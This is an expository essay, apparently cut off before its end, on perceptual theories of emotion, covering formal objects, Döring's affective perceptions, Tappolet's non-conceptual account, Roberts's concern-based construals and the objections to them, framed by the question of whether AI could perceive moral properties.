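# Emotions as Perceptions of Value, and Whether AI Could Perceive Moral Properties

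## What does it mean to say that an emotion perceives a value?

Perceptual theories of emotion hold that to have an emotion is to have something presented to you as good or bad in a particular way, much as sight presents a tomato to you as red. In *Seeing What to Do*, the philosopher Sabine Döring (2007) describes a case in which you see someone harshly punish a toddler for accidentally dropping his ice cream. You become indignant and step in to protest. Döring claims that in being indignant you see the punishment as unjust. If you then judge that it is unjust, you take the emotion at face value, as you take your eyesight at face value when you judge that the cat is on the mat. If that is right, people get some of their grasp of right and wrong by feeling, which raises the question of how much of that grasp an AI system that feels nothing could have.

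Emotions in this sense are episodes that last seconds or minutes and are about something. These features distinguish them from moods, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* explains. Perceptual theories also don't cover standing dispositions, such as the love in Milona's (2021) example of Cassandra, who loves Sasha even while Cassandra is asleep.

In the toddler scene, your indignation has an object, a formal object and a cognitive base, which are easy to confuse. The object is the punishment, which is what your indignation is about. The formal object is injustice. Anthony Kenny brought the term "formal object" into the modern debate in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) defines it as the property you implicitly ascribe to a thing by having that emotion about it. The formal object of fear is danger, and that of sadness is loss.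 The cognitive base is the perception, memory, belief or imagining that supplies the emotion with its object, which here is your seeing and hearing the scene. If you had read about the punishment in a newspaper, the base would have been different, but the object and formal object would have been the same. If another bystander finds the whole thing funny, her amusement has the same object and base as your indignation but a different formal object.

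People do confuse an emotion's base with its object. Othello's jealousy is based on his belief that Desdemona loves Cassio, but it is about the supposed fact that she does, not about his belief. Döring points out that if you ask Othello why he is jealous, he will say "because Desdemona loves Cassio", without mentioning his beliefs.

Philosophers use formal objects in three ways. The first is to explain what makes an emotion the type it is. A vanished friend, a failed exam and a melting glacier have little in common, yet a person can be sad about any of them. Deonna and Teroni, in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, explain this by saying that the sad person apprehends each as a loss. The second is to make odd emotions intelligible. Anger at a friendly gesture, for example, makes sense once you realise that the angry man could have taken the gesture as an insult. The third is to determine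 when an emotion is correct. The first use is disputed, and Teroni himself, in *Emotions and formal objects* (2007), gave reasons to doubt that formal objects distinguish one type of emotion from another.

### Correct emotions and justified emotions

An emotion is correct, or fitting, when its object has the property that is the emotion's formal object. Fear of a dog is correct if the dog is dangerous, and incorrect otherwise. Correctness is roughly to emotions what truth is to beliefs. An emotion can be correct without being justified, or justified without being correct, just as a belief can be true by luck or false despite good evidence.

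Echeverri's *Emotional Justification* describes one emotion that is justified but incorrect and another that is correct but unjustified. By "justified" Echeverri means epistemically permitted, given the person's reasons. In the first case, Youna is elated because a reliable witness tells her that her father's health has improved. The witness is mistaken, so her elation is incorrect, but she had no reason to distrust the witness, so it is natural to call it justified. In the second, Carlos is shaking at the sight of a small spider in his bathroom. His therapist has told him that most spiders in New York City are harmless, and he tells himself that he should not be afraid. Unknown to him, this spider is venomous, so his fear is correct but unjustified.

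Those reasons usually come from the cognitive base. Someone afraid of a dog might explain that it has big teeth and is moving erratically, and she knows both things because she can see the dog.

Correctness also differs from moral propriety. In another of Echeverri's examples, you laugh at a sexist joke in front of your boss, Julia. Your amusement may be morally bad, and it may be bad for your career, but whether it is correct depends only on whether the joke is funny.

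### Where the value comes in

Philosophers distinguish the content of a mental state from the attitude a person takes toward it. In Deonna and Teroni's example, Mary has looked out of the window and believes that it is nice outside, while Jean, who has not opened the blinds yet, wants it to be nice outside. They have different attitudes toward the same content. If Mary had seen rain, her attitude would still have been belief, but with a different content.

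According to perceptual theories, your indignation at a punishment represents the punishment as unjust, so the injustice is part of the emotion's content. Philosophers call this evaluative content. The main rival, the attitudinal theory, places the injustice in the attitude instead. On that view, the content of your indignation is only the punishment, and indignation is an attitude towards it that is correct only if the punishment is unjust.

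Milona's comparison with belief makes the rival view sound less odd. If you believe that it is raining, the content of your belief is that it is raining, not that "it is raining" is true. Truth comes in because to believe something is to take it as true. Similarly, on the attitudinal theory, to be angry with someone is to represent that person as having wronged you, where "as having wronged you" belongs to the way of representing rather than to its content. Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, describes the content view as dominant and the attitude view as newer, and finds the main considerations on both sides wanting. One difficulty in choosing between the two views is that they can agree completely about when an emotion is correct. On both, indignation at the punishment is correct if, and only if, the punishment is unjust.

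### Feeling, availability and valence

Döring uses the example of a gorilla in a zoo to show that a person can evaluate a thing as dangerous with or without feeling fear. You and a friend both think the gorilla is dangerous, but your friend is terrified while you trust the bars and are calm. When you notice that someone has left the cage door open, you become afraid too, though you would have called the gorilla dangerous even before then.

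At least part of what changed is the felt character of your state, or what it is like to be in it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished between two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning, speech and the control of action. Your calm evaluation of the gorilla lacked the felt character of fear, but it was access conscious from the start. You could have used it to warn a child to stay back from the bars, or to answer a question about which animals in the zoo might kill you. In ordinary human life, felt character and availability usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them lets a person perceive danger or injustice.

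Döring borrows from Peter Goldie the idea that an emotion involves a "feeling towards" its object, which is more than a bodily sensation. The fear you feel towards the gorilla is about the gorilla, whereas awareness of your pulse or tense muscles is awareness of your own body. You can be absorbed in a threat, and experience it as a threat, without noticing or reflecting on your fear.

Emotions also have a valence, a positive or negative side. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists fear, disgust, anger, sadness and shame among the negative emotions, and hope, trust, joy, pride and admiration among the positive ones. Valence can be understood as how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion feels, but there are other accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jesse Prinz holds that fear includes a marker that amounts to "less of this!" and motivates avoidance. This description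 alone doesn't imply that the marker is felt.

### What makes a punishment unjust

In this debate, a "value" is a property of a particular thing, event or situation, such as the funniness of a joke, the danger of a path or the injustice of a punishment, rather than an ideal such as friendship or solidarity. Things have these properties because of other facts about them. For example, a punishment may be unjust because it is harsh and the child being punished is a toddler who dropped his ice cream by accident. These non-moral facts are the base features of the injustice. On the usual view, if two punishments were alike in every non-moral respect, one could not be just and the other unjust. The toddler's crying may be a good sign that something is wrong, but it is probably not what makes the punishment unjust, since he might cry as hard at bedtime.

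Other values depend on further facts in the same way. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, say that a dog is threatening because it has sharp teeth and behaves erratically, and that stepping on your toes on purpose is offensive because it invades your personal space. They also stress that a single value can have very different base features. Someone may offend you by treading on your foot, reading your private emails, keeping you waiting for an hour at the doctor's, or ignoring you at work. These acts have almost nothing in common physically, so a list of physical features would be a poor guide to what is offensive.

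Moral properties such as injustice and cruelty are only one kind of evaluative property. A lightning strike can be dangerous, and the death it causes is a loss, but the strike is not unjust, because injustice in the ordinary sense involves how someone treats someone else. Moral values may also differ from others in how much they depend on the person who has the emotion. Deonna and Teroni contrast pride at your daughter's graduation with indignation at a newspaper report of a father who has viciously beaten his toddler. The pride is appropriate partly because she is your daughter and you are attached to her. The indignation would be appropriate even if you had no attachment to the toddler and did not care about justice (though in that case you would hardly feel it). They take such cases to encourage a mixed view, subjectivist about some values and objectivist about moral ones, while noting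 that most philosophers want one answer for all values. Either way, someone could be an excellent judge of danger and still fail to recognize injustice, since skill with one sort of value does not guarantee skill with another.

### From bodily feelings to judgments to perceptions

For most of the subject's history, philosophers took emotions to be feelings. In the best-known version of this view, which William James published in 1884, you perceive a danger, your body reacts, and your awareness of the reaction is the fear. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral reactions in fear and anger are too alike to tell the two emotions apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later research has not fully settled the matter. A deeper problem is that people can justify their emotions with reasons, which they can't do for a sensation like lower back pain. You can defend your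 anger, for example, by pointing to someone's contemptuous tone. If indignation were only a flush and a pounding heart, it would be hard to explain its connection to injustice.

In the second half of the twentieth century, Robert Solomon, Martha Nussbaum and others revived a Stoic idea and identified emotions with judgments. On this view, your anger at a man is your judgment that he has wronged you. This gives the emotion an object, a formal object and a standard of correctness. But it seems to leave out the emotion itself, since, as Deonna and Teroni observe, a person can judge that living in Tokyo is dangerous without being afraid of living there. Infants and animals are also a problem for the view, because they appear to feel fear, but judging arguably requires concepts and an ability to withhold assent that they lack.

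The case that did most to change philosophers' views is fear that persists against a person's own judgment. When you stand on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon, you can judge that it is perfectly safe and still be afraid. An emotion that persists although you judge that its object lacks the relevant value is called a recalcitrant emotion. Hume's example in the *Treatise* is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles at the drop though he knows that the iron will hold him.

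If fear is a judgment of danger, then the visitor on the platform contradicts herself by judging that it is both dangerous and not dangerous, but she does not seem to be making that mistake. Döring compares her with someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length appear unequal. It is absurd to say "I know they are the same length, but I don't believe it", but sensible to say "I know they are the same length, but I see one as longer", because seeing does not commit you to the truth of what you see. Döring calls this conflict without contradiction and holds that fear on the platform works the same way. The drop appears dangerous to the visitor emotionally, but she does not endorse that appearance. Nussbaum's answer was that people can hold contradictory judgments at once. Her critics replied that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to the visitor,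 though some of them think the comparison with illusions understates her irrationality.

The perceptual theory had other attractions. Perceptual experience, like emotion, is felt and is about the world. An animal can also see red without having the concept of red, much as it may fear something without having the concept of danger. Tappolet (2016) develops the theory against its judgmental rivals on grounds like these.

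Perceptual theorists differ on how literally to take the word "perception". On a strong reading, emotions are perceptions in the same full sense as seeing and hearing. In Prinz's version, an emotion is literally a perception of changes in the body, and through them it represents something like danger. Most perceptual theorists make the weaker claim that emotions resemble sense perception in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a list of these from Tappolet: both have a salient felt character, arise automatically, represent the world as being a certain way and so can be correct or incorrect, and give a person reasons for belief that further evidence can defeat.

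When Döring writes that emotions are perceptions, she means only that they play the role of perception in supporting judgments and actions without inference. She denies that they are sense perceptions. Deonna and Teroni reply that if the word "perception" only points to a few shared features, it misleads, and philosophers should drop it and explain the features directly. This dispute is partly about a word, but the moral interest of the theory depends on one of the proposed similarities, that indignation can give you a reason to believe that a punishment is unjust in the way that seeing the cat gives you a reason to believe that it is on the mat.

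## How do the main perceptual theories work?

Indignation can give you a reason to believe that a punishment is unjust only if it represents the punishment as unjust without being that belief itself. Christine Tappolet, Sabine Döring and Robert Roberts each describe a state that could do this and compare it to perception, but they disagree about what a creature needs in order to have it.

### Fear without the concept of danger

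Tappolet holds that emotions are, in essence, perceptual experiences of evaluative properties. She prefers "perceptual experiences" to "perceptions" because emotions can misfire. Nobody can perceive that a grey cat is black, but you can have an experience of a grey cat as black. In the same way, your fear of a harmless dog is an experience of the dog as fearsome, and it counts as perceiving something only if the dog really is fearsome. ("Fearsome" is her word for the formal object of fear. A fearsome thing is one that calls for fear, as dangerous things usually do.)

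Tappolet agrees with judgment theorists that fear represents its object as fearsome, but she thinks it does so without concepts. She uses "concept" to mean a component of thought that explains inferences. For example, you can infer from "this cat is black" and "this crow is black" that at least two animals are black. To explain why this inference works, you have to suppose that all three thoughts share the component *black*. A visual experience of a jagged blue mountain range seems to have no such components. It is more like a picture of the mountains, while the judgment that they are jagged and blue is more like a description.

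Emotions can still involve concepts. You can't fear a financial meltdown without the concept of one. But you don't need the concept of the fearsome, because the fear itself represents the meltdown as fearsome. Tappolet's account can therefore allow for fear in animals, such as a sparrow's fear of a cat.

### What the likenesses to the senses are for

Tappolet argues mainly by analogy that it makes sense to count emotions as perceptual experiences, because they share so many features with seeing and hearing. These features play different roles in the argument.

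One similarity is felt character, which lets Tappolet keep what was right in the old view that emotions are feelings. Emotions are also automatic. You can breathe slowly to avoid panic, or go for a walk until you are less angry, but you can't simply decide to be afraid, any more than you can choose to see white snow as orange. So an emotion is a reaction rather than something you do. It is usually a reaction to something in the world. A huge dog running at you causes your fear much as a blue poppy causes your experience of blue. Tappolet extends this to imagination. If you vividly imagine walking along a narrow cliff, your fear responds to what the imagined cliff is like.

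These features alone would give Tappolet's view little support, since an itch is also felt, comes on automatically and usually has a cause. According to Tappolet, fear differs from an itch because it has correctness conditions. People criticise a man's fear of a harmless little spider because the spider isn't fearsome, but they don't criticise his itches in this way. Some philosophers reply that an itch represents the state of the body, but people assess the man's fear by checking whether the spider is fearsome. Correctness conditions also separate emotions from desires. Even the most foolish desire doesn't misrepresent the world, because the world has to change to satisfy a desire. Having correctness conditions is the most important likeness between emotions and perceptions, since without it there would be no reason to think that emotions represent anything.

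Tappolet uses recalcitrant emotions to show that emotions are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that a person's other mental states have only a limited effect on them. When you watch an angry tiger through solid iron bars, knowing that the bars are solid may do little to reduce your fear. She adds that the emotion isn't always mistaken in such conflicts. If you are afraid on a street at night while judging that there is nothing to fear, your judgment may be wrong.

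One objection is that beliefs often end emotions. If you fear that a friend was hurt in an accident and then learn that he is unharmed, your fear goes away. Tappolet answers that a belief was the cognitive base of the fear, so changing the belief affects the fear, but the connection is causal rather than inferential. You don't derive your fear from premises or your relief from your earlier fear. She calls this inferential isolation.

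The last likeness is that both perceptions and emotions vary by degree. Colour experience varies continuously with the colours themselves, in finer gradations than anyone has concepts for. Emotions vary in intensity, and Tappolet thinks the intensity corresponds to how much of the value a thing has. Borrowing from the philosopher C. D. Broad, she observes that intense fear might suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

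Tappolet takes isolation and fine gradation as signs that emotions represent values without concepts. This part of the argument is less secure. Supposing takes the same concepts as judging, yet you can suppose that it is raining while judging that it isn't, without contradicting yourself. So being able to fear the tiger and judge yourself safe without contradiction shows that fear isn't a judgment, but it doesn't show that fear is free of concepts. The sparrow is better evidence for that, if sparrows really lack the concept.

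The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the support that emotions give to beliefs as another of Tappolet's likenesses between emotion and perception, but in her own chapter it is a consequence of the perceptual theory. If fear makes you aware of fearsomeness when nothing interferes, it is plausible that a belief you base on fear is prima facie justified, meaning justified unless something counts against it. If she had assumed from the start that emotions justify beliefs, she could not use the theory to explain why they do. She describes this kind of justification as a minimal status that is not difficult to attain.

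### How an emotion could justify an action and also cause it

Döring compares emotions to perceptions mainly to explain why someone would get up to stop a punishment and not just believe that it is unjust. She describes an emotion as an occurrent conscious state with a certain feeling and a certain kind of content, and she calls it an affective perception because the feeling is part of how it represents its object.

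An affective perception presents its content as correct. When you are indignant on the toddler's behalf, the injustice strikes you as real. You can resist this impression, as you can when a snake on a woodland path frightens you but you suspect that it is only a slow worm. But most of the time people operate in what Döring calls a default mode, and believe what they see and feel because it doesn't occur to them to ask whether conditions are normal. This involves no inference. You see a vertical line with a dot above it as the letter *i* without reasoning from the line and the dot to the letter, and Döring thinks that you see the injustice of the punishment just as immediately.

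She applies this to an old puzzle about reasons. A normative reason justifies an action, and a motivating reason explains why somebody acts. Döring is an internalist in the sense that she thinks a normative reason must be able to motivate, even if other motives sometimes defeat it. Externalists deny this. They think a man could judge that it is wrong to maltreat his wife and be unmoved, unless he also has a separate motive, such as sympathy for her. Döring objects that sympathy could equally move him to help his wife commit a crime. If sympathy happens to make him stop maltreating her, he does the right thing, but not because it is right.

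Internalists have trouble finding a mental state that can both justify an action and motivate it. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume begin with desires, which they understand as dispositions to bring something about. Döring replies with Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. His urge explains what he does but gives him no reason to do it. Kantians begin with judgments about what a person ought to do. These can justify an action, but Humeans doubt that a judgment could move anyone by itself. Some philosophers try to combine the two views by adding a general desire to do whatever you judge you ought to do. Döring argues that if this desire is a mere disposition, it is no better than the urge to turn on radios, and it would be equally rational to take a drug that got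 rid of it.

Her own solution is that emotions can do both jobs. In the toddler case, your indignation presents the punishment as unjust, and so as something that ought not to have happened. You take this at face value and judge accordingly. The "ought" in this judgment concerns how the world should be, and doesn't yet imply that anyone should act. Grief involves the same kind of "ought", though no one can undo a death. To get from this judgment to an action, you also need to believe that protesting could prevent more punishments like this one, and that you have the power and the responsibility to try. You then conclude that you ought to protest. Your indignation justifies this conclusion by way of your first judgment, and Döring claims that the indignation's motivational force passes to the conclusion in the same way.

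Döring thinks indignation has motivational force to pass on because an emotion represents its object in light of the person's concerns. To be indignant is to see that the world has departed from how it ought to be, in a respect that matters to you, and this moves you whether or not there is anything useful to do. She avoids saying that indignation contains a desire, because emotions also move people who have no goal. Someone may jump for joy, or kiss a picture of a former lover, without trying to achieve anything by it.

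The account fits some ordinary failures to act. Döring allows that a judgment can lose motivational force as it gets further from the emotion that supports it, and that fear or embarrassment can keep a bystander in her seat. But the account is about judgments that come from emotions, and Döring assumes that the bystander would not have judged the punishment unjust if she had not been indignant. Another bystander might reach the same judgment by applying a principle about proportionate punishment while feeling nothing, and it is not clear what would move him to act. Döring also gives too little support for the idea that an emotion passes its motivational force to a judgment. When one state justifies another, it normally provides grounds for belief, and it takes a further argument to show that it also passes on an impulse to act.

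### The father and the fire

Döring appeals to concerns to explain why emotions move people, while Robert Roberts includes concerns in his definition of emotion. In *Emotions: An Essay in Aid of Moral Psychology* (2003), he proposes that emotions are concern-based construals.

Lacewing's *Review of Roberts, R. Emotions* explains that a construal is an impression in which one thing appears to you in terms of something else. The simplest examples are puzzle pictures such as the duck-rabbit, which you can see as a duck or as a rabbit. When you see the duck, that is how the drawing looks to you, not an interpretation you add after seeing neutral lines. A construal is an emotion when a concern (a desire, aversion, attachment or interest) enters into the way its object appears. Many construals have nothing to do with anyone's concerns, so they are not emotions.

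The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the theory with a father who fears that a fire will hurt his daughter. He construes the fire as dangerous, and this construal is based on his desire that nothing bad happen to her. A man next to him who doesn't care about the girl could see the same flames from the same distance, and even expect them to reach her soon, without being afraid for her. The father wouldn't be afraid either if he saw the flames as a stage effect, even though he loves her as much as ever. So fear requires both the construal and the concern. According to Roberts, the father's love also affects how the fire looks to him.

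Roberts also gives a schema for each type of emotion. In his schema for fear, as the philosopher Brandon Yip reports it, you construe something as an aversive possibility that has a significant probability and calls for avoidance. For the father, the possibility is that the fire will burn his daughter. It is aversive because he loves her and probable because the flames are close, and he sees it as something to prevent. His fear therefore has a good deal of internal structure. Yip contrasts this account with views like Tappolet's, on which experiencing a thing as fearsome is more like seeing it as red.

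Because the father's fear represents both a situation and its importance, it could be wrong about either. The fire might be on the far side of a river, or it might be close but threaten only an old coat that he overvalues.

It is hard to say what a concern is without referring to emotions. Tappolet describes caring for someone as a disposition to be happy when things go well for her, afraid when she is under threat, and so on. If that is all a concern is, saying that the father is afraid because he is concerned doesn't explain much. Roberts could say instead that the concern is a desire. But a climber may want to be safe, see the drop below her as a threat, and calmly check her rope. Roberts would have to say that her desire isn't entering into her perception in the right way, and it is hard to say what the right way is without mentioning fear.

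### Concepts, concerns, motives and feelings

Perceptual theorists disagree less than they seem to about whether emotions require concepts. Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018), in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, contrast Tappolet's non-conceptual content with Roberts's "conceptually-laden construals". Tappolet objects that construing a thing as fearsome is as intellectually demanding as judging that it is, which would mean that the sparrow couldn't fear the cat. On Lacewing's reading of Roberts, however, the structure of the emotion is part of the experience in adults, while in infants and animals it is a structure that can be put into concepts, presumably by us. If so, the sparrow could construe the cat as a threat without being able to think "threat". Döring sets the issue aside in *Seeing What to Do*, though she has argued elsewhere that emotional content is non-conceptual.

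The theories differ over the role of concerns. Roberts thinks concerns are essential to emotions, and Döring also thinks that emotions represent things in light of what matters to the person. Tappolet's definition doesn't mention concerns. She accepts that whether you fear rain may depend on whether you have planned a hike or have a garden that needs water, but she treats this as an influence on the emotion, and her theory doesn't require a creature to care about something before it can perceive a value.

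Their views of motivation follow from this. For Roberts, an emotion is as much a matter of wanting as of representing, so we should expect the father to run towards his daughter. Döring puts the motivational force in the affective perception itself and refuses to call it desire. Tappolet thinks emotions often motivate but don't have to, since you can admire an alpine landscape without wanting to do anything about it. She argues that even fear can occur without a desire, using Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who is terrified by a green slime in a horror film but stays in his seat. Charles would be irrational if he wanted to escape from something he believes is unreal, and he would be torn if he wanted both to escape and to watch, which he doesn't seem to be. Tappolet concludes that he is afraid but has no desire to escape.

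Kurth and colleagues are not persuaded. Charles may only be excited and startled. Or he may have a desire to get away that ranks below his desire to see the film, so he isn't torn. Or he may be afraid in the way that makes people freeze. Each of these seems about as plausible as a fear without a motive, so the example is weak evidence. The landscape example supports Tappolet better, but it shows only that some emotions don't motivate.

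Feeling matters most to Döring. Suppose you find a man's behaviour amusing because it is so over the top, but your friend doesn't see the humour. If you point out the features that make it funny, your friend might work out that the behaviour is probably amusing, by calculating probabilities or by what Döring calls "a purely intellectual pattern recognition". In her view, he would be making a prediction and, strictly speaking, would not be in a position to call the behaviour amusing. She is more cautious about extending this claim to danger, since anyone can infer that a gorilla in an open cage is dangerous. Her argument leaves open the important question of whether injustice is more like danger or more like being funny.

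Tappolet regards emotions as typically conscious. She is inclined to reserve the word "emotion" for states that involve feelings, and thinks that most supposedly unconscious emotions are felt but unnoticed, like anger at your partner that you recognise only when a friend points it out. But her theory doesn't stand or fall with this, since she says that the likeness to sense perception would survive even if some emotions were unconscious. Roberts goes further and allows emotions that nobody feels. To feel an emotion, according to him, is to construe yourself as being in it, and you can be wrong about that. Lacewing finds this unclear. A person can be caught up in an emotion without reflecting on it, and remember later what it was like. Roberts's account of feeling seems to leave out such experiences, so it is hard to tell whether an emotion that you don't feel, in his sense, has any felt character.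 (Prinz's bodily theory gives bodily feeling a larger role than any of the three.)

### Is the emotion the representation, or does it only contain one?

A typical episode of fear involves much more than representing something as fearsome. Tappolet lists the sight or sound of the thing, an appraisal of it, bodily changes, a facial expression, feelings, effects on attention and thought, and a tendency to act. A perceptual theorist has to decide which of these make up the fear and which only accompany it.

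On the identity version of the theory, fear is an affective representation of danger and nothing more. The pounding heart and the urge to run are not parts of fear, but causes or effects of it, or things that usually accompany it. On the parthood version, an affective representation of danger is one part of fear, and the urge to run may be another. Tappolet's wording fits both versions. She writes that emotions "are, in essence" perceptual experiences, which suggests identity, and that they "involve" a kind of perceptual experience, which is compatible with parthood.

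The choice affects which objections a theory has to answer. Kurth and colleagues argue against what they call the identity claim, on the grounds that perceptions only inform us about the world, while emotions also shape how we respond to it. A parthood theorist can agree and assign the response to another part of the emotion. An identity theorist has to show either that the motivation isn't essential to the emotion or that the representation itself can motivate. Tappolet uses the example of Charles and the slime to argue the first, and Döring argues the second. As a fallback, Tappolet is willing to let people call emotions "quasi-perceptions", so long as they agree that emotions represent values and are not judgments.

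Parthood has its own problem, which Döring's criticism of "add-on" theories brings out. These theories describe an emotion as a judgment, or a belief and a desire, and then add a feeling as a separate ingredient. Döring objects that they never explain why the ingredients belong together. If a feeling merely accompanies a judgment or results from it, we have two states and no reason to call them one emotion. A parthood theorist can avoid this by saying that the feeling belongs to the representing part, but still has to explain what connects that part to the rest.

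If an affective representation of danger is only a part of fear, a creature might have that part without the others, and so be presented with danger without being afraid. This would be impossible if the representation were identical to fear.

### What a creature would need

On Tappolet's account, perceiving danger takes little intellect. A creature needs states that dangerous things trigger automatically, that are correct or incorrect depending on whether the thing is fearsome, that grow stronger with the degree of danger, and that contrary information doesn't easily switch off. It doesn't need language or a concept of danger, but it does, at least typically, need to be conscious. Perceiving injustice demands more, because a creature can't be indignant at a punishment unless it can grasp that someone is being punished, which takes a fair amount of understanding. The extra demand doesn't come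 from the concept of injustice.

On Döring's account, perceiving value through emotion always requires consciousness, because the feeling is part of what represents the value. A creature must also have concerns, since an affective perception shows it how things stand with what matters to it. Consciousness and concerns might be enough for it to see that something is wrong and be moved. To act for a reason, in Döring's sense, it must also be able to endorse what it feels or refuse to, and to connect the resulting judgment with beliefs about what it can do. A sparrow that flies from a cat could meet the conditions for perceiving danger without having these further abilities.

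On Roberts's theory, the creature has to care about something, and its caring has to affect how things appear to it. An observer who cared about nothing could sort dangerous fires from harmless ones without error and still have no emotional perception of danger. A creature that did care might have such a perception without being aware of it. Emotional perception of injustice also requires caring. Someone who is indignant on the toddler's behalf must already care about the toddler, how people treat children, or fairness.

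## Where does the comparison with the senses break down?

Critics of the perceptual theory argue that emotions differ from seeing and hearing in many ways. Some of these differences matter only if you insist on calling an emotion a perception. Others, if they are real, would mean that indignation doesn't make anyone aware of injustice.

### No organ, and perhaps no modality

You see with your eyes, but you have no organ for danger or injustice. Tappolet accepts this and replies that perception doesn't require an organ. Proprioception, your sense of where your limbs are and how they're moving, relies on receptors in the joints that hardly count as a sense organ. Speech perception arguably draws on both sight and hearing and has no organ of its own. She defines perception broadly, as a kind of awareness of things and their qualities. On that definition, the missing organ shows only that emotions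 aren't *sensory* experiences, and she never claimed they were.

In *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, Whiting (2012) raises a harder version of the objection by asking in what modality, or manner, emotions represent things. When you see a red apple, you represent it visually. Fear can't represent danger through one of the five senses, since people who are blind and deaf can be afraid, and people with no sense of smell or taste can be disgusted. The usual answer is that fear represents danger through feeling. But Whiting finds that the feeling in fear is an unpleasant, edgy sensation in the guts and limbs, and that no danger appears in it, whereas an apple does appear in the experience of seeing one.

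Whiting argues that feelings aren't about anything, even when they seem to be. If you feel a smug pleasure on realising that you built a certain house, he says the smugness belongs to a complex state that includes both the realisation, which is about the house, and the pleasure it arouses, which isn't about anything. He also rejects Prinz's suggestion that fear represents danger because it evolved to be caused by danger. Thunder indicates lightning in a similar sense, because lightning causes it, but thunder has no content. Adding the requirement about evolution is still too permissive, because it would give content to the behaviour of individual cells.

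The best reply is Goldie's idea of "feeling towards", which Döring adopts. When you notice the open cage, the gorilla itself feels menacing, rather than you having an edgy sensation and a separate thought about a gorilla. Whiting answers that the edgy sensation is the only feeling there. Both sides are relying on introspection, which may not be able to settle the question. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, point out that when you reflect on how an emotion seems, you bring in concepts that the emotion itself may not involve. They use this against philosophers who find danger in the feeling of fear, but it is an equal problem for Whiting, who may be separating the feeling from its object only by reflecting on it. So he hasn't shown that feelings can't present values, only that perceptual theorists need to explain how they do. The comparison with proprioception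 doesn't help explain this.

### Emotions need something to work on

You can't fear a dog without some other mental state about it (a cognitive base), such as hearing it bark, but you can see a dog without one. Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, call this objection important but underappreciated.

Tappolet concedes that emotions are less direct than vision, but she doesn't see why indirect access shouldn't count as access. In *Emotion as High-Level Perception*, Yip compares emotions to seeing a tree as a pine or a face as sad. Many philosophers think people have this kind of high-level perception, in addition to seeing colours and shapes. Seeing a face as sad depends on seeing the mouth and eyes, but it is still seeing if high-level perception exists. Yip argues that many of the differences critics cite between emotions and perception are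 ones that other philosophers have cited against high-level perception.

Kurth and colleagues think the cognitive base makes it hard to explain how emotions justify beliefs. Seeing a box on the table gives you first-hand justification for believing that it is there, partly because sight gives you direct access to the box. If fear gives you only indirect access to the dog, it is unclear how it could justify a belief in the same way. As they read Tappolet, she answers that fear depends on its cognitive base for access to the dog but gives you direct access to the dog's fearsomeness. They ask what could explain this difference. Roberts could say that you apply evaluative concepts to the dog's teeth and posture, but Tappolet can't, because she thinks fear represents fearsomeness without concepts. She could point out that the dog's teeth and temper make it fearsome, but that doesn't explain how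 you become aware of its fearsomeness.

Yip's comparison seems a good answer for fear of a dog in front of you, but it works less well for many moral emotions. You can be indignant about a punishment you've only read about, but you can't see a pine tree by reading a description of one. When an emotion's cognitive base is a belief, the emotion has no close parallel in vision, and the critics are right to ask what it adds to that belief.

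### "Why are you angry?"

If someone asks why you think there is a yellow station wagon in the street, "I see one" is a sufficient answer. *From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements* (Deonna and Teroni, 2012) contrasts this example with anger. If someone asks why you think a remark was offensive, you might answer that you are angry at it, but the next question will be why you are angry. The philosopher Michael Brady argues more generally that a perception ends requests for justification when conditions are normal and you have no reason for doubt, while an emotion typically doesn't. When you are angry, you go back over the remark and the tone of voice, looking for evidence that your anger is right.

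Deonna and Teroni conclude that emotions are not a primary way of finding out about values, whereas sight is a primary way of finding out about the shapes and colours of nearby things. But on their account, a man insulted for his origins can be justifiably angry without first judging the remark offensive. His anger is justified if he is aware of features of the remark that make it offensive in that situation.

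One of Tappolet's replies is that an emotion can inform you about a value even if nobody knows whether the emotion is justified, because it can be correct either way. This reply is weak, because a lucky guess can also be correct without making you aware of anything.

She also argues that people ask for reasons for emotions because of what values are like, not what emotions are like. The features that make a dog fearsome, such as its teeth and temper, are also reasons to fear it. A poppy's colour also depends on other features, such as how its petals reflect light, but nobody offers those as reasons for seeing it as blue. The difference seems to be that the frightened person is aware of the dog's teeth, while the person looking at the poppy is not aware of how its petals reflect light. If so, people ask for reasons because emotions have cognitive bases, which is a fact about emotions, contrary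 to her argument.

Tappolet's best reply, which she takes from Adam Pelser, is that when you point to the features of a remark, you hope the other person will have the experience you are having, just as when you point through a window at the rain. People do argue this way ("listen to how he said it"). But someone who attends to the tone of a remark may conclude that it was offensive without feeling any anger, whereas anyone who looks out of the window sees the rain.

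Brady, Deonna and Teroni have the stronger argument here. Tappolet can keep her modest claim that anger gives some initial support to the belief that a remark is offensive. But once you have found the reasons for your anger, they seem to support the belief without it. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* traces a similar pattern in objections by Brady and András Szigeti, who both grant that emotions help people gain knowledge of value, but argue that emotions can do this only if there is another way to gain it.

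### Is it irrational to be afraid on the platform?

Bennett Helm used recalcitrant emotions against the perceptual theory, although they were supposed to be its great success because fear on the glass platform resembles a visual illusion. There seems to be something irrational about being afraid of a drop when you are sure you can't fall, but there is nothing irrational about a stick half in water looking bent to you after you have judged that it is straight. Brady adds that the visitor to the platform ought to change either her fear or her judgment, whereas it makes no sense to tell someone to stop seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. Grzankowski (2023) describes a rational pressure between the emotion and the judgment, which goes away when the person revises one of them.

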